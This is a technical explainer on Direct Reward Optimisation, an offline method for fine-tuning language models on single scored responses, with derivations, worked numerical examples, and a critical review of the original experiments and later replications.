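# Training language models offline on single scored responses instead of preference pairs

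## Scored responses, preference pairs and the regularised objective

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that they adjust it with feedback on how good its own answers are. The usual name for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most methods for it need comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Offline training on single scored responses does without comparisons. Each record in the dataset holds a prompt, one response and a score, and the dataset stays fixed while the model trains. The central method of this kind is Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*,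 developed mainly at Google DeepMind. (It has nothing to do with distributionally robust optimisation, which shares the abbreviation.)

### Two kinds of record

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list the components of an Ethernet cable and clicks thumbs-up on the answer. This adds a triple (x, y, r) to the log, where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is a number, here 1 for thumbs-up. Richemond and colleagues call such records single-trajectory data, in which the trajectory is the single response. A preference pair instead contains a prompt, two independent responses to it, and a label showing which response a rater preferred.

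Besides a button press, a score can also be a rating on a scale, the output of a reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate a response), or the result of an automatic check. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that the natural score for a programming task is the share of test cases that the code passes. Turning such a score into a preference loses information, because the label "better" is the same whether one response passes one more test case than the other or fifty more.

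The main argument for single scored responses is that they are more abundant than preference pairs. People who use a chatbot see one answer at a time, so their feedback concerns only that answer. Pairs rarely arise in ordinary use because somebody has to generate a second response and show both to a rater, who is usually paid. Richemond and colleagues add that comparison gets harder as models improve, since raters must then choose between two strong responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), whose paper *KTO* proposes a loss for single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, likewise describe such labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. The argument is plausible, but neither group gives figures for it, and a large supply of ratings is less useful if the ratings are biased.

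A developer can split a preference pair into two single records, one good and one bad, but can build a pair from a single record only if the log contains another response to the same prompt.

### Policies, log-ratios and the KL divergence

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x).

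Two policies matter besides the one being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has typically been fine-tuned on example answers. The logging policy, μ, produced the responses in the dataset. It may be an older version of the model, a different model, a mixture of several, or people. Richemond and colleagues assume only that the data come from some unknown policy, which is realistic for a log built up over months.

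The log-ratio compares the trained policy with the reference on one response:

log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

All logarithms here are natural. If the reference gives a response probability 0.3 and the trained policy gives it 0.6, the log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. A log-ratio of zero means no change, and a negative one means training has made the response less likely. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that, in code, the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so computing a log-ratio takes one pass through each of the two models.

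The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the log-ratio over the responses of the trained policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. It measures how far training has moved the model, weighting each response by its probability under the trained policy. Responses that the trained policy hardly ever gives therefore contribute almost nothing, however much their probability has changed.

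Training is offline when it uses a fixed dataset and online when new responses keep arriving. It is on-policy when the current policy has just produced the responses, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these two distinctions as separate, although they often coincide in practice. Even if a model generated the whole fixed dataset, the data become off-policy after the first update, because the update changes the model slightly. How much this matters depends on coverage, the extent to which the logged responses include those that the trained policy would give.

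Offline training is attractive mainly because it is simpler and takes less compute than online training, which has to generate text from a large model throughout. The other way to stay faithful to the current policy is importance sampling, which weights each logged response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the logging policy μ. Richemond and colleagues reject this because the weights can vary enormously. The weights also can't be computed when μ is unknown.

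### The objective

Training needs a statement of what counts as a good policy. The standard one in RLHF, which DRO shares, rewards a high average score and charges for distance from the reference. For one prompt x it asks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is an average over responses drawn from π, and τ, a positive number, is the regularisation strength, which sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. Many papers write β for it. The full objective averages J over prompts, but if the policy can be any distribution for each prompt, the problem can be solved separately for each one.

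Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. A policy that strays too far from that text can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the best policy would give the single top-scoring response every time.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and τ = 1. If training changes nothing, the average score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 and the KL divergence is zero, so J = 0.7. If the trained policy always gives C, the average score rises to 2, but the KL divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so J falls to 0.391, which is worse than not training at all. The policy that maximises J lies between these two, and there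 is a formula for it.

### The closed-form solution

The formula is older than its use on language models. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite Peters and Schaal (2007), among others, for it. Rafailov and colleagues give a full derivation in an appendix, and Lambert follows the same derivation in very small steps in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

Since the KL divergence is itself an average over π, both terms of the objective fit inside one average:

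J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − τ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Next, write the score as τ log exp(r/τ), which changes nothing, and merge the two logarithms:

J(π) = −τ E_π[ log ( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) ) ) ]

This looks almost like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The denominator takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. The trouble is that these products are not probabilities, because they do not sum to one. Their sum is the partition function:

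Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) = E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/τ) ]

where E_ref is an average over responses from the reference policy. Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper distribution, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative (Gibbs' inequality), and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy.

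It helps to have a name for the first term, which Richemond and colleagues write as V*:

V*(x) = τ log E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/τ) ]

Then Z(x) = exp(V*(x)/τ), and the solution reads

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / exp(V*(x)/τ)

V* is the normalising term, one number per prompt, that makes the optimal probabilities sum to one. It is also the highest value the objective can reach on that prompt, since J(π*) = V*. This is why the literature treats V* as a value function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected return from a given starting point.

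The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real network has a limited number of parameters shared across all prompts, so it can only approximate π*. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, whatever its score.

### The three responses worked through

For the small example the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Response | Reference probability | Score r | exp(r/τ) | Product | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
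|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The products sum to Z = 2.793, and V* = log 2.793 = 1.027. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal probabilities. Under them, the average score is 1.350 and the KL divergence is 0.323, so the objective is 1.027, which equals V*. This is higher than the objective for the untrained model (0.7) and for the policy that always gives C (0.391).

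The choice of τ changes the answer a good deal. With the same three responses:

| τ | Optimal A | Optimal B | Optimal C | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.839 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.027 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.731 |

When the penalty for departing from the reference policy is small, the policy puts nearly all its probability on C, and V* approaches the highest score, 2. When the penalty is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and V* approaches the reference policy's average score, 0.7. In general, V* lies between that average and the maximum.

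### What V* does to a single score

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the equation on which DRO and its relatives rest:

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

(Anyone who checks this against the DRO paper will find the sign of V reversed in its Appendix D, and a missing factor of 1/τ on V* in the remark after its first theorem. Both look like misprints, as the main equations are correct.)

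The left side is the score minus V*, and the right side is the log-ratio that the best policy should have. V* is therefore the threshold above which a response should become more likely and below which it should become less likely. In the example, C scores above the threshold of 1.027 and A scores far below it. B's score of 1 is positive and higher than the reference policy's average of 0.7, but its probability should still fall slightly, from 0.3 to 0.292, because C scores so much higher that it takes probability from the other responses.

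Whether B should gain probability thus depends on τ and on the scores of other responses, which the record (x, B, 1) does not contain. At τ = 10, the threshold V* drops to 0.731 and B should gain probability. If τ stays at 1 but C scores 0 instead of 2, V* falls to 0.416 and the optimal probability of B rises to 0.538.

The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, because only the difference between a score and V* matters for training. If a rater adds 5 to every score for a prompt, V* also rises by 5, so r − V* and the optimal policy stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any two score functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy.

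### How a second response removes V*

With two responses to the same prompt, V* disappears. Write the equation once for each and subtract:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = τ log [ π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − τ log [ π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ]

V* depends only on the prompt, so it has the same value in both equations and cancels. For C and A, the left side is 2 − 0 = 2, and the right side is 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2. Neither calculation requires knowing that V* is 1.027.

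Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), the standard method for preference pairs, follows from this cancellation in one more step. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On this model a person would choose C over A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and C over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues replace the difference in scores by the difference in log-ratios and then fit the policy by maximum likelihood, so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss on one pair is

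−log σ( τ log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − τ log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Every quantity in it comes from running the two models on the logged text, so it can be computed without training a reward model, generating text or knowing V*.

### One response leaves it in place

A single scored response supplies only one of the two equations. Its score is known, but the policy's log-ratio, which training is supposed to set, and V* are both unknown. Without a second equation to cancel V*, the first cannot determine both.

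Guessing V* has consequences. Take the record of B with its score of 1, and suppose that a training method aims for the log-ratio r − V with some guess V in place of the true value:

| Guess for V | Target log-ratio for B | Implied probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.815 |
| 0.7 (the reference average) | 0.300 | 0.405 |
| 1.027 (the true V*) | −0.027 | 0.292 |
| 2 | −1.000 | 0.110 |

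The same thumbs-up can nearly triple the probability of B or cut it by almost two thirds. A guess of zero means that the raw score alone determines how the probability changes. Applied to all three responses, this gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which is impossible because they sum to more than 1.

Computing V* exactly is infeasible for a real model because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and the number of responses grows exponentially with their length. Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy, so one could estimate it by sampling responses from that policy and scoring them. But this requires a way to score new responses, which a log of user clicks does not provide. Matrenok and colleagues also point out that the exponential magnifies high scores, so rare, very good responses can dominate the average, and a small sample will often miss them. Even in the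 example, where C is not rare, ten draws from the reference contain no C about one time in ten. At τ = 0.1, such a sample would give an estimate of V* no higher than 1, while the true value is 1.839.

Methods that learn from single scored responses under this objective have no second response, so they must deal with V* another way. DRO trains a separate function alongside the policy to predict V* for each prompt. Other methods use a rougher baseline in place of V*, or transform the scores so that V* becomes a known constant.

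## Direct Reward Optimisation: fitting a policy and a value by least squares

DRO learns V* with a second neural network, the value network, which takes the prompt x and outputs a number V(x). Training fits this network and the policy together by least squares, minimising the squared difference between the score minus V(x) and τ times the log-ratio over the logged responses.

### The loss

For the optimal policy, the score minus V* equals τ times the log-ratio on every response. For any other policy π, or any other function V, some error remains:

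δ(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x) − τ log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

This error is the residual. Richemond and colleagues square it, average it over the log and halve the result:

L(π, V) = ½ E[ δ(x,y)² ]

The average runs over the prompts in the dataset and over responses from the logging policy μ. The factor of ½ only cancels a 2 in the derivatives. To compute the residual for one record, a program reads the score from the log, runs the policy and the reference policy on the logged response, and runs the value network on the prompt. It generates no text and does not need the probabilities that μ gave to the responses.

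In the example with three responses, suppose that τ = 1 and that a large log contains A, B and C in the reference policy's proportions. Four combinations of policy and V then give these losses:

| Policy | V | Residual for A | Residual for B | Residual for C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.550 |
| untrained | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.305 |
| optimal | 0.7 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.054 |
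| optimal | 1.027 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the untrained model, the best V is the average score, 0.7. No V brings its loss to zero, because A, B and C have different scores but all have a log-ratio of zero. In the third row, the policy is optimal, but the loss is positive because V is too low.

Richemond and colleagues use the name DRO for a family of algorithms that enforce the same condition in different ways. The version with a trained value network is DRO-V, and nearly all their experiments use it. (DRO-P, a cheaper variant, drops the value network.)

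### Why there is only one minimum

The first theorem in the DRO paper states that the pair (π*, V*) minimises the loss, and is the only pair that does so if μ and π_ref have the same support. The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero.

The first half holds because every residual is zero at (π*, V*), so the loss is zero, and an average of squares can't be negative.

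For the second half, suppose that some other pair (π̃, Ṽ) also has zero loss. Its residual must then be zero on every response that μ can produce. Since the supports are the same, these are all the responses that the reference policy can produce, and on each of them

π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / exp(Ṽ(x)/τ)

When both sides are summed over all these responses, the probabilities on the left add up to 1 and the numerators on the right add up to Z(x), so exp(Ṽ(x)/τ) must equal Z(x). Hence Ṽ = τ log Z = V*, and substituting this value into the formula for π̃ gives the formula for π*.

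The proof implicitly assumes that π̃ gives no probability to responses outside the reference policy's support. This holds for language models, because their output softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

The theorem means that, in practice, the training procedure can adjust V and π as if they were unrelated, even though V* normalises π*. The requirement that probabilities sum to one brings V to the right value.

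This works only if the log contains every possible response. Suppose it contains A and B but never C. Zero loss then requires a log-ratio of −V for A and 1 − V for B, but places no condition on C, which gets the remaining probability. At V = 1.027 this gives the correct policy, with C at 0.529. At V = 2 it gives A a probability of 0.068, B 0.110 and C 0.822. The loss is zero in both cases, and for every other V above 0.274, the point at which A and B use up all the probability. The log determines how likely B is relative to A, but not the probability of C.

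### The two gradients

Write θ for the parameters of the policy and φ for those of the value network. The derivative of ½δ² is δ times the derivative of δ. Within δ, only V(x) depends on φ, and only log π(y|x) depends on θ, because the reference policy is frozen. For one record, the gradients are

for φ: −δ ∇V(x)

for θ: −τ δ ∇log π(y|x)

Gradient descent updates both networks using the same residual. When a response scores higher than V(x) plus τ times its log-ratio, the update raises the value network's prediction for the prompt and the policy's probability of the response. When the response scores lower, both decrease.

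Writing out δ splits the policy's gradient into two parts:

−τ [ (r − V) ∇log π − (τ/2) ∇(log [π/π_ref])² ]

The first part resembles the update in policy-gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, which make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline. Here V does more than a usual baseline because the responses come from logged data. The second part replaces the KL penalty by pulling the log-ratio of the logged response back towards zero.

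Richemond and colleagues then multiply the policy's gradient by 1/τ. They report that this works better in practice, and suspect that the loss is otherwise much more sensitive to one network's parameters than to the other's. The factor τ in front disappears, which leaves

−[ (r − V) ∇log π − (τ/2) ∇(log [π/π_ref])² ]

Algorithm 1 in the DRO paper multiplies the squared log-ratio by ½, where this derivation gives τ/2. The derivative of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times ∇log π, so the printed version multiplies ∇log π by r − V − log-ratio instead of r − V − τ log-ratio. The two are identical at τ = 1, but at other settings the printed algorithm trains the policy and the value network on different equations. In the example at τ = 5, V* is 0.763 and the optimal probability of C is 0.256. With V fixed at V*, the printed update would push the probability of C towards 0.689.

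This is probably a misprint, since the general formula earlier in the paper is correct. It doesn't affect the main results, which use τ = 1. But the paper also reports runs at τ = 0.1 and τ = 5, and outsiders can't check which formula produced those without the original code.

It is also unclear how much the factor 1/τ matters. The experiments use the AdaFactor optimiser, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so a constant factor should largely cancel.

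### One update with numbers

A DRO-V training step draws a random batch of records, computes the residual for each, averages the gradients and adjusts both networks. In a version small enough to work by hand, a single adjustable number replaces the value network, and three adjustable numbers, one per response, replace the policy. A softmax turns those three numbers into probabilities. The example starts from the untrained policy and V = 0, with τ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and uses the record of B, which has a score of 1.

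The log-ratio is zero, so the residual is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. V rises by 0.1 × 1, to 0.1. B's logit rises by 0.07, and those of A and C fall by 0.05 and 0.02. After the softmax, the probability of B has risen from 0.3 to 0.324, which makes the log-ratio 0.077. The residual on the same record is now 1 − 0.1 − 0.077 = 0.823. A little more than half of the reduction came from V and the rest from the policy.

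B has become more likely, although its optimal probability is slightly below 0.3. Later updates correct this when the log contains all three responses. C scores 2, so its records keep raising V, and once V is above 1, the residual for an unchanged B is negative. If the steps are small, repeated passes over A, B and C bring V to 1.027 and B's probability to 0.292.

### One response per prompt

Single-trajectory data is meant to allow for prompts with only one logged response, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. It concerns an average over every response μ could produce, and it requires every response the reference policy could give. A log with one response per prompt doesn't meet this requirement for any prompt.

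If the log contains only the record (x, B, 1), the loss is zero whenever the log-ratio of B equals 1 − V. Setting V = 1 and leaving the policy unchanged meets this condition, so the value network can fit perfectly by memorising the score while the policy learns nothing. Every guess for V in the earlier table fits equally well when paired with its implied probability of B, so the loss can't distinguish the true V* from the others.

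The result of training then depends on the starting values and the learning rates. In the small model above, with very small steps and equal learning rates, starting from V = 0 leads to V ≈ 0.62 and a probability for B of about 0.44. Starting from V = 2 leads to a probability for B of about 0.19. If V starts at 0 but learns ten times as fast as the policy, it absorbs most of the residual, and the probability for B only reaches 0.32. All three runs use the same thumbs-up and finish with zero loss.

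When the method works, it is because neither network treats each prompt separately. For example, ten prompts might ask nearly the same question in different words, each with one logged response. Five have A, three have B and two have C. If both networks respond to the ten as if they were one prompt, the log in effect contains every response to it, and the only perfect fit is the optimal policy with V = 1.027. If the value network instead distinguishes the ten prompts, it can output 0 for those with A, 1 for those with B and 2 for those with C, which gives a perfect fit with the policy unchanged. The policy must generalise too, because one that memorised each prompt separately could fit all ten records for any shared V above 0.391.

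So the learning signal comes from the difference between a response's score and the value network's prediction from the prompt alone. The network should learn only how high responses to that kind of prompt tend to score. The theorem doesn't establish how well a large network does this on real logs, with millions of unrelated prompts and one click each, and the experiments in the DRO paper don't isolate it.

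### The experiment

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts, responses and scores. They rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. They trained two sizes of T5, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older Google language model in which one half processes the prompt and the other half generates the response. Google had already fine-tuned both models to follow instructions, and Richemond and colleagues also used these starting models as the reference policies.

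Both models were trained on batches of 32 records. The smaller model took about 21 hours to train for 40,000 steps on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and the larger took about two days to train for 20,000 steps on 32 chips. The researchers then had two models answer the same test prompts and used a third, PaLM 2, to judge which answer was more helpful and better fulfilled the instruction. The method used for comparison was KTO, the loss for responses labelled desirable or undesirable.

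| Share of comparisons won | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% ± 0.3 | 81.5% ± 1.0 |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% ± 0.7 | 78.2% ± 0.7 |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

DRO-V clearly improves on the starting model and beats KTO at both model sizes. The margins of error come from five sets of 1,000 test prompts, so they reflect the choice of prompts and not variation between training runs. The researchers saved each model every 2,000 steps and kept the version that did best against the starting model, which probably inflates the results for both methods a little.

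Measured against the starting model, the advantage over KTO shrinks from 11.4 percentage points for the smaller model to 3.3 for the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a large advantage for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Richemond and colleagues describe the study as limited in scale and number of tasks.

PaLM 2's preferences are also only a rough guide to quality. The paper prints eight pairs of answers from the larger models, and DRO-V's answer is longer in most of them. One prompt asks whether a book review is a "Good Review" or a "Bad Review". KTO's model answers "Good Review", while DRO-V's writes a paragraph that calls the tone positive and the sentiment ambivalent. The paper says that DRO-V's answers tend to be more helpful and focused, but it doesn't report average lengths, so readers can't tell how much of the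 win rate comes from PaLM 2 favoring longer answers.

### What the design choices contribute

The remaining tests used the 770M model and measured how often it beat the starting model. The first varied the regularisation strength:

| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

DRO-V at its worst setting of τ does better than KTO at its best, but KTO's best setting was the largest value tried, and a larger one might have done better still. The researchers reused these settings for the 3B model without a new search, so neither method's τ was tuned for the model on which their results were closer.

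Learning rates mattered less. Changing the rate for both networks together gave 73.7% at 0.00001 and between 78.4% and 78.9% at the three higher settings up to 0.0005. Changing it for the value network alone gave 76.8%, 78.0%, 78.9% and 79.1% as the rate rose.

That last result has some bearing on the one-response problem. If the value network mainly memorised scores, making it learn faster would leave less for the policy to learn, and the win rate should fall. It rose slightly, which suggests that memorising wasn't the main effect here. The result could be due to good generalisation between prompts or equally to the dataset having several responses to a prompt. Richemond and colleagues conclude instead that the factor 1/τ in the policy's update is "all the more important", but these runs appear to use the default τ = 1, where the factor has no effect.

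The largest effect came from the architecture. After 10,000 training steps, the four variants did as follows against the starting model:

| | One value per batch | Several values per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With one network, the policy's own outputs also serve as the value estimates, and most of the improvement disappears. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of comparisons. When the variants with several values were compared directly, two networks beat one 74.7% of the time. A developer therefore has to train a second network, which takes more memory and computing time, although the reference policy's probabilities on the fixed log need computing only once.

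Using a single value for the whole batch gives every prompt the same threshold, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt counts as better than a good answer to a hard one. This should hurt performance, but with two networks the drop is surprisingly small, at 4.5 points. A shared threshold provides most of the benefit on this dataset, which suggests either that V* doesn't vary much between its prompts or that the value network captures only part of the variation.

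The paper is also unclear about the alternative to a single value per batch, which it describes in one place as a value per token and in another as a value that depends on the prompt. The formulas have one V(x) per prompt, and the paper doesn't explain how per-token values would enter them.

### How far the comparison with KTO goes

KTO needs binary labels, but UltraFeedback has numerical scores, so Richemond and colleagues labelled a response desirable if its score was above its batch's average and undesirable otherwise. This labelling discards information that DRO-V keeps. In the example, a batch average of 0.7 makes B and C equally desirable, although C scores twice as high. It also adds noise, because the average varies between batches. The same record of B is labelled undesirable if it later appears in a batch with an average of 1.2.

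Some of DRO-V's advantage may thus come from using the full scores rather than from handling V* better. The paper doesn't test its motivating case, clicks on a thumbs-up button, where the feedback would already be binary and both methods would get the same information.

The experiment also does not test the main case, a log with one response per prompt. According to the dataset description, several records might share a prompt. Where they do, the value network sees different scores for the same prompt and cannot fit them all by memorising, so the one-response problem is milder than it would be in a log of user clicks. A simple check would have been to keep only one response per prompt and train again.

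The paper also has no pairwise baseline. Wherever a prompt had two responses with different scores, the researchers could have built a preference pair and trained with DPO on the same data. Without that comparison, the results show that DRO-V is better than one other single-response method, but not what a developer gives up by not using pairs.

### Other groups' runs of DRO

Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparisons in 2025. They argued that learning a policy and a value together gives up the simplicity and stability of methods like DPO, and noted that DRO had no open implementation. Groups that wanted to compare against DRO have written their own versions, with conflicting results.

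In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) come closest to repeating the original experiment. They propose a competing method, RPO, which estimates V* from the logged scores without a value network. They trained RPO, DRO and KTO on UltraFeedback, using instruction-tuned T5 models with 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters. At every size, RPO beat DRO in 83% to 85% of comparisons judged by the language model Mistral and 65% to 75% of those judged by LLaMA.

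These poor figures for DRO are hard to trust as a measure of the method, because RPO beat the untrained starting model about as often as it beat DRO. For the 783M model, RPO won 84.2% of comparisons against the starting model and 84.9% against DRO with Mistral as the judge, and 73.0% and 74.8% with LLaMA. This version of DRO therefore seems to have barely improved on the starting model, whereas Richemond and colleagues reported wins in 78.9% of comparisons with a nearly identical model. Either DRO is easy to get wrong or this implementation had a fault.

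The paper gives little evidence for deciding between the two. Faye and colleagues attribute DRO's weakness to unstable joint training, but they show no training curves that would reveal instability, and the original tests showed little sensitivity to learning rate. They also set τ to 1 for every method, which was the worst of the three settings for KTO in the original study. They once expand DRO as "distributionally robust optimisation" instead of Direct Reward Optimisation. Their announcement of public code doesn't mention the DRO baseline.

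*ShiQ* (2025), which proposes another offline method, includes a baseline with the same name, but this doesn't settle the matter either because the baseline has no value network. It minimises the variance of r − τ log-ratio among responses to the same prompt, so it needs at least two responses per prompt.

The more favourable evidence comes from mathematics. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, tested DRO as a baseline for their own method, DQO, which treats every token as a separate decision. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Qwen2.5-Math and the other on Google's Gemma. Each model wrote 20 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers marked them right or wrong. They then trained the model on its solutions with several methods, including DPO, which used pairs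 of a right and a wrong solution, and rejection sampling, which used only the right ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved when the model always picks its most probable next token. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Training | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 17.0 |
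| Rejection sampling | 82.0 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 21.7 |
| KTO | 78.6 | 61.3 | 50.5 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 23.2 |
| DRO | 79.9 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 24.6 |

DRO beats KTO in every column. Both methods used the same right-or-wrong labels here, which answers part of the objection to the original comparison. DRO is roughly level with DPO: counting five further measurements, with randomly sampled answers and with problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it is ahead in five cases and behind in four, never by more than 2.3 points. Rejection sampling, the simplest method in the table, beats DRO on every Qwen measurement, by more than 10 points in one case, and loses to it on every Gemma measurement.

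Ji and colleagues were promoting their own method, which outperformed DRO on every measurement, but nothing suggests that they handicapped DRO relative to KTO or DPO. Their results show that DRO can work on models larger than T5 and with binary scores. However, having 20 solutions to every problem gave their value network far more data than one response per prompt would, and neither they nor the other groups have tried DRO on a log with only one response per prompt.

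## Other ways to estimate the prompt's normalising term

Several methods estimate the threshold without a value network. They use the rest of the batch, other responses to the same prompt, or new responses sampled from the reference policy and scored by a reward model or automatic check. If the data is a log of user clicks with one response per prompt, the developer can use only the batch, unless they first train a reward model on the clicks.

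### The batch average

DRO-P, the variant of DRO without a value network, starts from the best V for a fixed policy. Write u for the score minus τ times the log-ratio. The loss on one prompt is then half the average of (u − V)², and the number that minimises an average of squares is the mean:

V^π(x) = E_μ[ r(x,y) − τ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Substituting this for V turns the loss into half the variance of u across the responses to the prompt. The variance is zero under the optimal policy, because u then equals V* for every response. The substitution is exact, but computing a variance requires at least two responses to the same prompt. With exactly two, minimising the variance means matching the difference in scores to τ times the difference in log-ratios, which makes the method pairwise.

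To keep to one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues compute the variance over a training batch, in which every record has a different prompt. For a batch of B records, with ℓ for the log-ratio and bars for batch averages, the loss is

L = (1/2B) Σ_i (u_i − ū)², where u_i = r_i − τ ℓ_i

The average ū also changes with the policy, but its contribution to the gradient cancels because the differences u_i − ū sum to zero. This leaves

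∇L = −(τ/B) Σ_i [ (r_i − r̄) − τ (ℓ_i − ℓ̄) ] ∇log π(y_i|x_i)

which is DRO-V's gradient for the policy, with ū in place of V(x).

The gradient in Algorithm 2 of the DRO paper differs from the derived one. It multiplies ∇log π by the raw score r_i instead of r_i − r̄, and it weights the variance of the log-ratios by τ instead of τ/2. The larger weight has the same effect as doubling τ. The missing subtraction is more serious. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the printed formula pushes up the probability of every response that users liked but never directly pushes down the probability of one they disliked. In the paper's experiments, the scores averaged zero over the dataset, so r̄ was small and the subtraction mattered less.

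Even the correct gradient gives every prompt in the batch the same threshold. Suppose responses to an easy prompt have a mean score of 0.9, responses to a hard prompt have a mean of 0.2, and a batch draws equally on prompts like these, so the batch mean is 0.55. At the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, an answer to the hard prompt that scores 0.5 lies below the batch mean, so the update makes it less likely. But the answer is good for that prompt, whose true threshold is at most 0.325, because with scores between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, V* can't exceed the prompt's mean score by more than 0.125. An answer to the easy prompt that scores 0.7 becomes more likely, although it is below average for that prompt.

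A larger batch doesn't remove this error, because it only makes the estimate of the shared threshold steadier. A smaller τ makes the error larger, since the error in the target log-ratio is the error in V divided by τ. If the shared threshold is off by 0.35, the target probability is wrong by a factor of 1.4 at τ = 1 and of 33 at τ = 0.1. Richemond and colleagues show that a shared threshold leads to the optimal policy if V* is the same for every prompt, but in that case there would be little need to estimate it per prompt.

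The DRO paper reports that DRO-P produced policies that beat the starting model but did less well than DRO-V, though it gives no win rates. The closest available figure is the 4.5 points that DRO-V lost when it used one value per batch, but prompts could differ much more in a log that mixes arithmetic questions with requests for poems than they do in UltraFeedback. DRO-P's advantage is that it needs only the log and the two policies.

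### The mean score of several responses

If a prompt has several scored responses, their mean score is a simple threshold that accounts for how hard the prompt is. But it is too low, because V* is always at least as high as the reference policy's mean score.

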